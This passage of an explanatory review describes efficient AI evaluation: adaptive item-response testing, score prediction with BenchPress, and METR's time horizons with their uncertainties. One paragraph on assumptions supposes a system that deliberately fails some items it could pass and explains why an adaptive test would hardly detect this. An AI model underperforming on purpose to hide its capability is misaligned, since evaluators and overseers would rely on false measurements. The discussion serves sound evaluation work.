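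### Forty-one items out of 5,600

Li and colleagues tested ATLAS on much larger records. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard had published the answers of thousands of models to the same questions. One of its tests was HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a short description. Li and colleagues removed items that nearly every model passed and items that barely correlated with the total score, which left 5,600. They calibrated these with the three-parameter model on 3,467 language models and kept another 386 models for testing. Because they had the test models' answers to all 5,600 items, they could compare the ability estimated from a short test with the ability estimated from the whole bank.

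With a target standard error of 0.1, ATLAS used 41 items on average. Its estimates differed from the whole-bank estimates by 0.157 on average, on a scale where most models lie between −3 and 3. A random sample of 100 items gave an average error of 0.240. If that error falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of items, as sampling error normally does, a random sample would need about 230 items to match ATLAS. Adaptive selection therefore reduced the number of items needed by roughly four fifths, which is a large reduction but smaller than comparing 41 items with the full bank of 5,600 suggests.

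To reach a standard error of 0.1 with 41 items, each item must supply about 2.4 units of information, ten times as much as a matched item on the medical test. In the two-parameter model, an item needs a discrimination above 3 to supply that much. The test was also less precise than stated. A standard error of 0.1 implies an average error of about 0.08, but Li and colleagues found twice that. Much of the gap seems to arise because they used different estimation methods for the short test and the whole bank. When they used the same method for both, the average error fell to 0.087.

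Relaxing the target to 0.3 shortened the test to the minimum of 30 items and raised the average error only from 0.157 to 0.165, so the last eleven items improved accuracy very little.

Results on the other tests were mixed. On ARC, a set of school science questions, ATLAS used 89 items and had less than half the error of a random sample of 100 (0.084 against 0.183). On the school mathematics test GSM8K, its 70 items did no better than 100 random ones. When Li and colleagues used the GSM8K ability estimates to predict each model's percentage score, the predictions were off by 3.9 points on average, compared with 2.6 for the random sample. An evaluator who only wants the percentage score may do better with random items.

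Ability estimates can give more stable rankings than percentages. Li and colleagues split each test into random halves and compared the rankings from the two halves. On WinoGrande, the rank correlation between the halves was 0.943 for percentages and 0.981 for abilities. On HellaSwag, which has far more items, the correlation was already 0.994 for percentages and rose only to 0.996 for abilities. Li and colleagues stress that between 23% and 31% of models moved by more than ten places when ranked by ability, but ten places is a small move among more than 3,000 models.

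### Following a model through training

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. Testing every checkpoint on large benchmarks is slow, and the score can jump up and down between checkpoints even when the model is steadily improving. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) used adaptive testing to reduce both problems.

Fluid Benchmarking always picks the most informative unused question and normally stops after a set number. It uses two-parameter item response models fitted to the answers of 102 language models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, with a separate ability scale for each of six benchmarks. The study then tested between 61 and 94 checkpoints from each of six other language models.

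Hofmann and colleagues measured validity by how well a result on one benchmark predicted a checkpoint's rank on another that tests similar abilities. For example, they used results on MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects, to predict ranks on ARC. They measured variance by adding up the changes in score between successive checkpoints and dividing by the overall change during training. With 100 MMLU items, Fluid Benchmarking cut the average error in predicted rank from 20.5 places to 10.7 and the variance measure from 49.7 to 6.3. It beat random sampling on both measures even with a fiftieth of the items.

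To find out where the improvement came from, they also tried randomly chosen items scored on the ability scale. The table gives averages across the benchmarks for 100-item tests. Lower is better in both columns.

| Method | Error in predicted rank | Variance measure |
|---|---|---|
| Random items, percentage score | 16.9 | 19.8 |
| Random items, ability estimate | 10.6 | 17.8 |
| Adaptive items, ability estimate | 8.7 | 6.1 |

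Replacing percentages with ability estimates produced most of the improvement in validity, and choosing items adaptively produced most of the reduction in variance. An evaluator who can't run an adaptive test can still get much of the improvement in validity by giving every system the same items and estimating abilities. The adaptive test's advantage in validity over random sampling shrank as tests grew longer, from 9.9 places with 10 items to 0.8 with 500.

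Adaptive selection also avoided faulty questions. On average, a random sample of 100 MMLU items contained 0.75 mislabelled items, and an adaptive sample contained 0.01. When an item's answer key is wrong, strong models are no more likely than weak ones to match it, so the item has low discrimination and the program almost never picks it.

Some benchmarks that looked saturated could still measure improvement. OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, had about the same percentage score on HellaSwag throughout the last 30% of its training, while its estimated ability kept rising. Most HellaSwag items had become too easy to show the improvement, but the adaptive test concentrated on the few that hadn't.

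### Graded answers

Many tasks have no single right answer. Evaluators score translations and summaries, for example, on a continuous scale, often with another model as the judge. In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026) extended adaptive testing to such scores. They kept the logistic curve but used it for the expected score, μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. Actual scores are normally distributed around μ with variance kμ(1 − μ), where k measures the noise in the scoring. At k = 1 the variance is the same as for a pass/fail item. The information in one score is approximately μ(1 − μ)/k, which is the two-parameter formula with a² replaced by 1/k.

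The average discrimination across nine combinations of dataset and scoring method was 3.17, which corresponds to a k of about 0.1, so a typical graded answer gave about ten times as much information as a pass/fail item with a discrimination of 1.

Balkır and colleagues calibrated the items on 17 models and used them to rank another four, repeating this with five different sets of four. Their program stopped testing a model once the model's place relative to its neighbours was sufficiently certain. It used about 22 items per model, or 2% of the data. Its rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.75 with the rankings from the complete data, against 0.62 for the same number of random items. Four models form six pairs, so these correlations correspond to ordering about 5.2 and 4.9 pairs correctly, on average.

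A fixed set of the most discriminating items did almost as well, at 0.71. But when Balkır and colleagues ranked three models from developers with no models in the calibration group, the fixed set put them in nearly reverse order on one dataset, while adaptive testing got the order mostly right.

The program's confident judgments about pairs of models were right 99% of the time. It called 51% of pairs ties, though only 26% were tied on the complete data. The 2% figure excludes the work of calibration, which the savings offset only after about 70 models.

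### An agent that keeps changing

Companies also test the same product repeatedly as they change it. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied an AI agent that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of users a month. The agent's main test has 519 questions and takes about three hours. The study used the results of 574 runs over 52 days. It calibrated the questions on the first half of the runs and checked how well a partial test would have predicted the pass rate on the full test in the second half.

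An adaptive test based on Rasch's model was less accurate than random sampling when the test was short. With 50 questions, its average prediction error was 6.46 percentage points, compared with 4.41 for random questions. The two methods were equally accurate at about 100 questions, and at 200 the adaptive test was more accurate, with an error of 1.37 points compared with 1.79.

This is probably because a single number describes this agent's versions poorly. One change might improve how the agent retrieves data and another might affect its calculations, so two versions with the same pass rate can fail different questions. The questions that best measure a single ability may also not represent the whole test. When She and Lin described each run by several abilities instead of one, the adaptive test beat random sampling at every length. With 200 questions, its error was 1.03 points.

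They nevertheless deployed a simpler method, which uses fixed sets of questions spread evenly over the range of difficulty. Sets of 200 questions had an error of 1.40 points. The company's system runs many questions at once, whereas an adaptive test has to wait for each answer before choosing the next question. A fixed set also lets developers see which questions a new version has started to fail. The same sets worked nearly as well on five other agents, with an error of 1.47 points, but She and Lin recommend recalibrating after any major change and running the complete test from time to time.

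### Assumptions behind the estimate

Tests that use a single ability scale assume that one number captures how test-takers differ. Hofmann and colleagues first tried one scale for all six benchmarks. One model, Amber, became less truthful during training. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell, but its estimated ability on the common scale rose. The calibration had given the most weight to TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend of improvement, which hid the decline. Using a separate scale for each benchmark solved this problem, but measuring more than one ability within a benchmark brought no consistent benefit.

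The models also assume that, among systems of equal ability, passing one item does not change the chance of passing another. Questions about the same passage can violate this assumption. Some correlation between answers is expected across systems, because strong systems pass more items than weak ones. But if the correlation that remains after accounting for ability averaged just 0.05 between 41 equally informative items, it would triple the variance of their total. Li and colleagues found an average of 0.004 on HellaSwag, which would raise the variance by only about a sixth.

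Each question must also be as hard for the new system as it was for the test-takers who supplied the calibration data. The medical test assumed that questions that are hard for students are also hard for language models. On ARC, Li and colleagues calibrated the questions on models released before May 2024 and tested later ones, and the average error rose from 0.084 to 0.126. Models stronger than the whole calibration group are harder to measure, partly because every question that no earlier model solved gets the same maximum difficulty.

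Memorisation breaks the assumption for particular items. Suppose a system with a true ability of 0 has memorised the answers to a fifth of the items in a bank where every item has a discrimination of 1. An adaptive test settles at the difficulty where the system passes half the items. That difficulty is about 0.5 here, because the system passes the memorised fifth and 37.5% of the rest. The estimate is therefore about half a unit too high, and a longer test would make the evaluator more confident in it without correcting it.

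Finally, the estimate measures capability only if the system makes a full effort and the evaluator has elicited its best performance. If the system deliberately fails one in five of the items it could pass, its estimated ability drops by the same half unit. The standard error stays about as small as before, because it depends on the items and the estimate, not on why the system failed.

An adaptive test is poorly suited to detecting either problem. On an ordinary test, a system that fails very easy items while passing hard ones produces a suspicious pattern. An adaptive test soon stops giving items that are much too easy or hard, because they carry little information about ability. On nearly all the remaining items, a system at the estimated level has about an even chance of passing, so hardly any pattern of passes and failures looks suspicious.

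## Predicting a new model's scores from a few results

An adaptive test shortens a single benchmark, but developers often report dozens. Alibaba's Qwen team listed 40 language benchmarks for Qwen3.5, and Moonshot AI listed 43 for Kimi K2.5. Scores on different benchmarks are correlated, and a model that does well in competition mathematics usually writes good code too. So an evaluator who has run five benchmarks might be able to predict the scores on the rest without running them.

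Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) argue in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* that a new model's scores can be predicted from a few results. They collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, mostly from developers' own announcements and reports. Only 23% of the resulting table is filled. Their program, BenchPress, estimates the missing scores with a method that film services use to predict how a viewer would rate a film she hasn't seen.

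### How BenchPress fills the table

BenchPress works as follows:

1. It converts each percentage score s to log(s / (100 − s)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100. A rise from 50% to 60% then counts as much as a rise from 90% to 93%.
2. It rescales each benchmark so that the known scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. It describes each score as m + a + b + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂. Here m is the average of the whole table, a is how far the model's own average lies above or below m, and b is the same for the benchmark. The numbers u₁ and u₂ belong to the model, and v₁ and v₂ to the benchmark.
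4. It starts with random values for the u's and v's. It holds the v's fixed and finds the u's that best fit the known scores, then does the reverse, and repeats. A small penalty on large values discourages it from fitting noise. It averages the results of ten random starts.
5. It calculates the missing scores from the formula and converts them back to percentages.

The products allow a model to be better at some kinds of task than its average suggests. If u₁ is positive for models that are unusually good at coding, and v₁ is positive for coding benchmarks, their product raises those models' predicted coding scores.

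Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose two products because two dimensions worked best when they hid known scores and tried to recover them. The main dimension in the completed table is general capability, which moves scores on all 133 benchmarks in the same direction. The other separates coding and long documents from competition mathematics and web research. They also found that two dimensions explained over 90% of the variation in parts of the table that had no gaps, but those parts are small, which weakens this evidence. One has 13 benchmarks but only six models, and six models can differ from their average in at most five dimensions. BenchPress also gives each model its own average, so it describes a model with three numbers.

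When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores, BenchPress predicted them with a median error of 4.6 percentage points. Using each benchmark's average score as the prediction gave an error of about 10 points. If two models' true scores on a benchmark were at least 5 points apart, BenchPress ranked them correctly 92% of the time. How much it improves on a simple guess depends on the table of scores. On scores from HELM, an older collection of benchmarks, its median error was 2.9 points, compared with 4.1 for guessing each benchmark's median score.

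The best-known result uses five benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields), Codeforces (competitive programming), MMLU-Pro (academic and professional subjects) and ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles). From a model's scores on these, BenchPress predicted the model's public results with a median error of 3.93 points. A cheaper set of five benchmarks had a median error of 4.55 points.

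Both figures make the method look somewhat better than it is. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the five benchmarks because they worked well on this table, and they say anyone with a different table should choose again. They also counted the five measured scores as predictions with no error. The average model has 31 known scores, so counting five as perfect makes the reported median only about the 40th percentile of the errors on the other 26.

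### How far to trust one prediction

A median error is a poor guide to how wrong a particular prediction could be, so BenchPress has a confidence layer, a second model that estimates the likely error of each prediction. The estimate depends on how much BenchPress's predictions differ from those of a dozen other methods and how much they change when the penalty changes. It also depends on how many scores the table has for the AI model and the benchmark, and how closely the most similar AI model and benchmark track them.

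This layer does identify the more reliable predictions. The 20% it rated most reliable had a median error of 1.83 points, compared with about 4.6 points for all predictions.

The layer also turns each estimated error into an interval. It takes predictions whose true scores are known, divides each actual error by the estimated one, and finds the value that 90% of these ratios fall below. If that value is 3 and the estimated error of a new prediction is 4 points, the 90% interval extends 12 points above and below the prediction.

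BenchPress's 90% intervals are about 27 points wide, so a model with a predicted score of 60% probably has a real score between 46% and 74%. By the usual formula, an evaluator could get an equally narrow interval by running about 37 randomly chosen questions from the benchmark, or about 24 if the score is near 80%. Running that many multiple-choice questions costs almost nothing, so BenchPress is more useful when each item is a long task for an AI agent and 37 attempts would be expensive.

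A predicted score also can't establish a floor on what the model can do, since the model has not done the tasks. The prediction combines the few measured results with patterns in other models' scores, so it will miss strengths or weaknesses peculiar to the new model, as well as memorisation of a particular benchmark. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge this, and say that running a benchmark can still reveal where a model fails and whether it has seen the test data.

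### Models released after the table

A more realistic test is to predict a model's scores using only models that came out before it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos did this for 27 models released in 2025, from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5.1. They gave BenchPress a few randomly chosen scores for each new model and had it predict the others. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

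Much of the apparent improvement from five scores to ten comes from counting known scores as perfect predictions. Grok 3 Beta had only 21 public scores. If ten of them count as having no error, the median of all 21 is the smallest of the errors on the eleven predicted scores, and the reported figure is just 0.5 points. The three models with more than 60 public scores are a better guide, because ten zeros affect their medians less. With ten known scores, the error was 4.2 points for GPT-5, 4.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

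The test shows that BenchPress can predict scores for new releases. But many of the 27 models were smaller or cheaper versions, such as GPT-4.1 nano, and were no stronger than models already in the table. So the test doesn't show how well BenchPress would do with a model that is stronger than all the others.

### When the new model is stronger

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested that situation directly, though for a different kind of prediction. They measured how well 11 methods could estimate a model's score on a complete benchmark from its answers to 50 of the questions, using 19 benchmarks with full results for at least 84 models each. The simplest method reports the percentage the model got right on 50 randomly chosen questions. The others also use earlier models' answers to all the questions.

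In one experiment, a random three quarters of the models served as the earlier ones, and the rest were the new ones whose scores had to be predicted. In another, the earlier models were the weakest half and the new ones were the strongest 30%. The table gives the average error in percentage points for five of the methods.

| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
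|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random sample with regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random samples, with regression | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Item response model combined with a weighted average | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Corrected estimator | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

For similar models, a random sample of 50 questions with regression beat nearly every more elaborate method. The regression uses earlier models' results to estimate how answers to those questions relate to the score on the whole benchmark. Searching through 10,000 samples for the best 50 questions improved the result by only 0.2 points, so most of the benefit came from the regression.

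For stronger models, the same regression had about three times the error of the plain average. None of the existing methods consistently beat the plain average. Quadrupling the number of questions more than halved the plain average's error, as expected for random error, but reduced the regression's error only from 13.6 to 11.1 points. Most of the regression's error is bias, which a larger sample does not remove.

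To see how such a bias can arise, suppose every earlier model failed the same 30 of a benchmark's 100 questions. A new model passes the other 70 and also 20 of those 30, so it scores 90%. A regression on the earlier models' results has no basis for giving the 30 questions any weight, because every earlier model has the same mark on them. It will predict about 70%. A plain average gives the new model credit for every sampled question it passes, so it has no such bias.

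### Why similarity matters

Prediction works when the new model tends to pass and fail the same questions as earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues measured this similarity as

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two models that each score 80% would agree on 68% of questions by chance, because both would pass 64% and both would fail 4%. If they agree on 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.5. For almost every method except the plain average, the prediction error was larger for models less similar to the earlier ones, though the relationship was often modest. For the random sample with regression, the correlation between similarity and error was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks.

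BenchPress also relies on similarity between models. Its error rose when Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed the models whose scores most closely tracked those of the model being predicted. It also predicted the scores of the newest third of models better from the middle third than from the oldest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that BenchPress can't reliably predict a model's scores when the table contains no closely similar model.

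### Correcting the plain average

The method that Zhang and colleagues added, augmented inverse propensity weighting, starts with the plain average and corrects it for a sample that happened to be too easy or too hard. It uses a regression to predict whether the new model will pass each question, based on which earlier models passed it. The regression learns this relationship from the new model's own answers to the sampled questions. The estimate is then

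sample average + (1 − n/N) × (average prediction for the other questions − average prediction for the sample),

where n is the number of questions in the sample and N is the number in the benchmark.

Suppose the new model passes 70% of 50 questions from a benchmark of 1,000. The regression predicts 66% for those questions and 60% for the other 950, which suggests that the sample was easier than the rest. The corrected estimate is 70 + 0.95 × (60 − 66), or 64.3%.

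This correction is fairly safe even if the predictions are poor. Because the sample is random, a regression that underestimates a strong model will usually do so by about the same amount on the sampled questions as on the others, so the subtraction removes the shared error. The earlier models only adjust an estimate based on the new model's actual results.

For stronger models, the correction beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but the gain was small. With 50 questions, it reduced the average error by 12.6%, about as much as asking 15 more questions would. With 200 questions, the reduction was only 2.3%.

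Zhang and colleagues also write that the plain average beats every other method if it gets twice as many questions, even for similar models, but their average errors support this only for stronger models. For stronger models, the plain average had an error of 3.1 points with 100 questions, compared with 4.0 for the corrected estimator with 50. For similar models, the plain average had an error of 3.3 points with 100 questions, while the best regression method had an error of 2.7 with 50.

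### Whether newer methods escape the problem

Methods published in 2026 have improved predictions for similar models, but they don't solve the problem of predicting stronger ones. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) choose questions that each reveal a lot about the total score without repeating what the others reveal. Their regression also includes pairs of questions, because passing both may reveal more than the two results considered separately. On benchmarks with pass/fail marks, this method predicted scores better than ordinary regression on a random sample of questions, provided that results from about 30 earlier models were available.

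The method still tended to overestimate the weakest models and underestimate the strongest. Bowyer and colleagues advise against using it for models much weaker or stronger than the earlier ones, because such models may fail or pass every chosen question. When they predicted stronger models' scores from those of weaker models, the corrected estimator did best.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos likewise say that BenchPress does not address the problem of predicting a stronger model from weaker ones alone. BenchPress can't use the corrected estimator as it stands, because the new model has answered no questions on the benchmarks being predicted, so there is no sample average to correct.

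Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, add the text of models' stored answers to the kind of score table BenchPress uses. When testing their method on a model, they left out all other models from the same developer. With 93 models on 18 HELM tasks, completing the table from scores alone gave an average error of 10.5 points, and adding the stored answers reduced it to 10.0. With only ten models, the error fell from 13.9 to 12.0. Predicting a model from an unfamiliar developer is harder than predicting one from a familiar developer, but it isn't the same as predicting a model that surpasses all earlier ones.

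An evaluator whose model may be the strongest yet should therefore test it on a random sample of items from each benchmark that matters to her. Predictions are more useful for the many versions that a developer tests during training, because most of them resemble versions the developer has already measured.

### How many questions a test is worth

The similarities that make results predictable also reduce how much we learn from additional results. If a model does better on one geometry problem than its overall ability suggests, it may well do so on the next, so the second answer partly repeats the information in the first. The residual correlation, r, measures how strongly answers to two questions are related after accounting for ability.

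Suppose that n equally informative questions have an average residual correlation of r. The variance of their average is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be if they were independent. They are therefore worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent questions. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people from one neighbourhood, and Leslie Kish's textbook *Survey Sampling* (1965) calls the factor 1 + (n − 1)r the design effect. As n grows, the value of the test approaches 1/r and never exceeds it.

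Even a tiny correlation matters in a long test. In July 2026, a researcher estimated r for Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems, at about 0.0008, using 70 language models' answers to about 1,000 of the problems. At that value, 40 problems give as much information as 39 independent ones, but 1,000 give only as much as 556, and 5,000 only as much as 1,000. The limit is 1,250, so for a model that scores around 80%, adding more problems with the same correlation can't narrow the 95% interval below about 2 points either way.

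These figures are rough. The researcher describes the work as a quick project, and the calculation assumes that every problem is equally informative. It also uses correlations across different models in place of the correlation within a single model. Other ways of calculating r from the same data gave 0.0013 and 0.0019, which would lower the limit to about 750 or 520.

Ideally, an evaluator would know r before paying experts to write a thousand problems, but a small pilot can't measure it well. With 200 problems, the estimate of r was 0.0015 with a standard deviation of 0.0010. One standard deviation either way puts the limit anywhere from 400 to 2,000 problems, and two standard deviations include r = 0, which would mean there is no limit. With 800 problems, the standard deviation fell to 0.00025, but by then the evaluator has paid for most of the test.

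This uncertainty hardly matters on short tests. The residual correlation that Li and colleagues found on HellaSwag is five times the Omni-MATH estimate, yet it would reduce the precision of their 41-item test only slightly. If that estimate is accurate, though, all 5,600 questions together provide only as much information as about 240 independent ones.

The limit of 1/r also assumes that new questions are as correlated as the old ones. In the reading test DROP, much of the correlation is between questions on the same passage, so an evaluator can lower the average by adding new passages instead of more questions about the old ones. Similarly, adding new topics or kinds of argument can lower the average correlation in a mathematics test that has too few of them.

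## METR's time horizon and the shortage of long tasks

The tests in the last two sections mostly used short questions, and evaluators had hundreds or thousands of them. One of the best-known measures of AI capability uses far fewer tasks, because some of them would take a skilled person more than a day. This measure, the 50% time horizon, comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task that a system completes half the time, where length means how long a human professional needs. People often mistake it for the time a system can work alone, but AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

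### How METR calculates a horizon

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes the set of tasks that METR adopted in January 2026, and METR's Alexander Barry (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, sets out the statistics. The procedure is as follows:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can mark. The January suite has 228, in about 80 families of similar tasks. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours.
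2. Professionals do the tasks against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times, which one very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable time, it uses an expert's estimate.
3. The AI system attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and each attempt passes or fails.
4. METR fits a curve of the system's chance of success against the logarithm of task length, giving less weight to each task in a large family. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.
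5. To get an interval, a computer draws a new suite at random from the old one: first families, then tasks within them, then attempts. Some tasks turn up twice and others not at all. The computer fits the curve again and repeats the whole exercise many times. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons is the interval.

The curve is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))),

where t is the task's length, h is the horizon and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Take a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, which is close to what METR found for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's model of February 2026. The curve then gives a 98% chance of success on a one-minute task, 82% on a one-hour task and 40% on a 24-hour task. METR also reports an 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β), which in this example is only about 70 minutes.

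### Human time as difficulty

METR's method is a form of item response theory. If ln h is the system's ability and ln t is the task's difficulty, METR's curve is the two-parameter formula, except that the slope varies by AI system instead of by item. The adaptive tests described earlier needed results from hundreds or thousands of previous test-takers to estimate each question's difficulty. METR bases difficulty on how long people take to complete a task, so it can place a task on the scale even if no AI system has solved it. The result is also in hours, which mean more to most readers than an ability of 1.2.

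METR has to assume that a task's difficulty for AI systems rises steadily with the time it takes people. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) checked this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's results for 26 systems. They estimated how hard each task was for the AI systems and compared that with the time it takes people. Human time was a good guide to difficulty over the whole range, but almost no guide between 2 and 30 minutes, where the longest tasks were hardly harder for the AI systems than the shortest. A rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

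When Nguyen and Fithian let the curve bend to follow that flat stretch, it predicted results on held-out task families better than the straight-line version. The change mostly affects systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the two versions nearly coincide for the strongest systems.

Length is only part of what makes a task hard. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across all the systems, Nguyen and Fithian found that a system's repeated attempts at a task all ended the same way 83% of the time, compared with the 60% or so they would expect if only length mattered. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide far less information than single attempts at eight different tasks, and the precision of a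 horizon depends mainly on how many different tasks have lengths close to it.

### Why the interval widens at the top

Few tasks are close in length to the time horizons of strong systems. The January suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or longer. METR had measured human completion times for only five of them and used estimates for the other 26.

The table shows how this affects the intervals. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR. The others come from *Time Horizon 1.1* and predate a March 2026 correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

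| System | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Estimate ÷ lower limit | Upper limit ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (original version) | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 min | 32 to 106 min | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| o3 | 2.0 h | 1.2 to 3.4 h | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 h | 2.0 to 8.0 h | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 h | 2.8 to 12.2 h | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 2.3 | 5.5 |

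For the earlier models, the interval runs from about half to about twice the estimate. An interval of 6 to 24 hours around an estimate of 12, for example, is lopsided in hours but symmetric on the logarithmic scale the curve uses. The interval for Opus 4.6 is lopsided even on that scale.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that all 31 long tasks took exactly eight hours. A system with a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6 should pass 56% of them. The standard error of a pass rate on 31 independent tasks is about 9 points. If the system scored one standard error low, at 47%, the same slope would put its horizon at 6.6 hours. If it scored one standard error high, at 65%, its horizon would be 22 hours. The slope is also uncertain, and at 0.4 those two horizons become 6 hours and 37 hours. The lower estimate changes little because it is close to the length of the tasks. The upper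 one is much longer than the tasks, so it depends on how the curve continues where there is no data.

The real suite has tasks on both sides of eight hours, but the same thing happens in the resampling. Opus 4.6 passes many tasks that take a few hours, which keeps the horizon from falling very low. Only its failures on the longest tasks keep the horizon from rising, and some of the random suites contain few of those tasks.

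More short tasks would not help much. In the example above, a one-minute task carries about a thirteenth as much Fisher information as a 12-hour task, because the system is almost certain to pass it. However many short tasks METR added, they would measure only the left end of the curve, and METR would still have to rely on the formula to estimate the task length at which success falls to 50%.

Barry found that this trust is misplaced. Under the formula, strong systems should pass nearly every trivial task, but they occasionally fail one. Those failures make the fitted curve shallower, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. When he changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better.

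Adding long tasks reduces the uncertainty. METR's January update raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

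### METR's checks on its own figures

The March 2026 correction concerned a regularisation penalty on steep slopes in METR's curve fitting. The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow, which raised the 50% horizons of strong systems and tended to lower those of weak ones. METR has since made the penalty too small to matter.

The mistake prompted Barry to check how much other choices mattered. He tried about a dozen ways of fitting the curve, including some with no fixed formula. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. Most gave a lower 50% horizon than METR's published method. The version that best predicted results on held-out task families gave every system the same slope. It put Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at a little over 8 hours, which is a third less than the headline figure but well inside the interval.

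He was least sure about how long the tasks take humans. He estimated that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of 4. The tasks listed as longest probably rank there partly because someone overestimated their length, which would inflate the horizons of the strongest systems.

Nobody can remove this noise from the data, so Barry added more to measure its effect. He drew 200 noisier versions of the task lengths at each of several noise levels, fitted the curve to each version, and extended the trend back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. Extending a trend beyond the data is risky, and Barry says he can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. In a cruder check, he treated every task longer than eight hours as taking exactly eight. Recent models'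 horizons fell by only 10 to 15%, so the long horizons can't be due to a few tasks with wildly overestimated lengths.

Another worry is memorisation, since about 15% of the tasks are public. Barry recalculated the horizons from the private tasks alone, and most changed by no more than 10%. Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from a few machine-learning tasks in a public set called RE-Bench. On four of these tasks, Opus 4.5 had passed between 0% and 50% of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 passed between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation, and Opus 4.6 is generally good at this kind of optimisation problem. Barry suspects that the successes are genuine and that the drop shows how much a handful of tasks can move a horizon. If so, the figure for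 private tasks is no more correct than the figure for all tasks, and they differ by nearly five hours because they come from slightly different tests.

A 50% success rate is too low for much practical work, so readers often ask for a 99% horizon. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. The number is plausible, since a system that fails 1% of the time would pass 300 independent tasks in a row only about 5% of the time. The tasks would also have to be nearly flawless. If 2% were broken, no system could score above 98%, and every system's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

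### Criticism from outside

Some critics think METR has misjudged how long the tasks take people. METR averages only the successful attempts, so if most people fail a task, its estimated length reflects only the few who succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that counting the failures would raise horizons by 28 to 47%. Kwa had already acknowledged in January that including failures would lengthen the tasks. METR left them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. Including them would raise the horizons about as much as Barry's adjustment for noise would lower them, so it isn't clear whether the published horizons are too high or too low.

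ErnestScribbler also calculated that if METR's times were all off in the same direction by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. The growth rate would hardly change, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. Kwa likewise regards the trend as METR's main result and puts little weight on any single horizon. When Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was estimated at 4 hours 49 minutes, he wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

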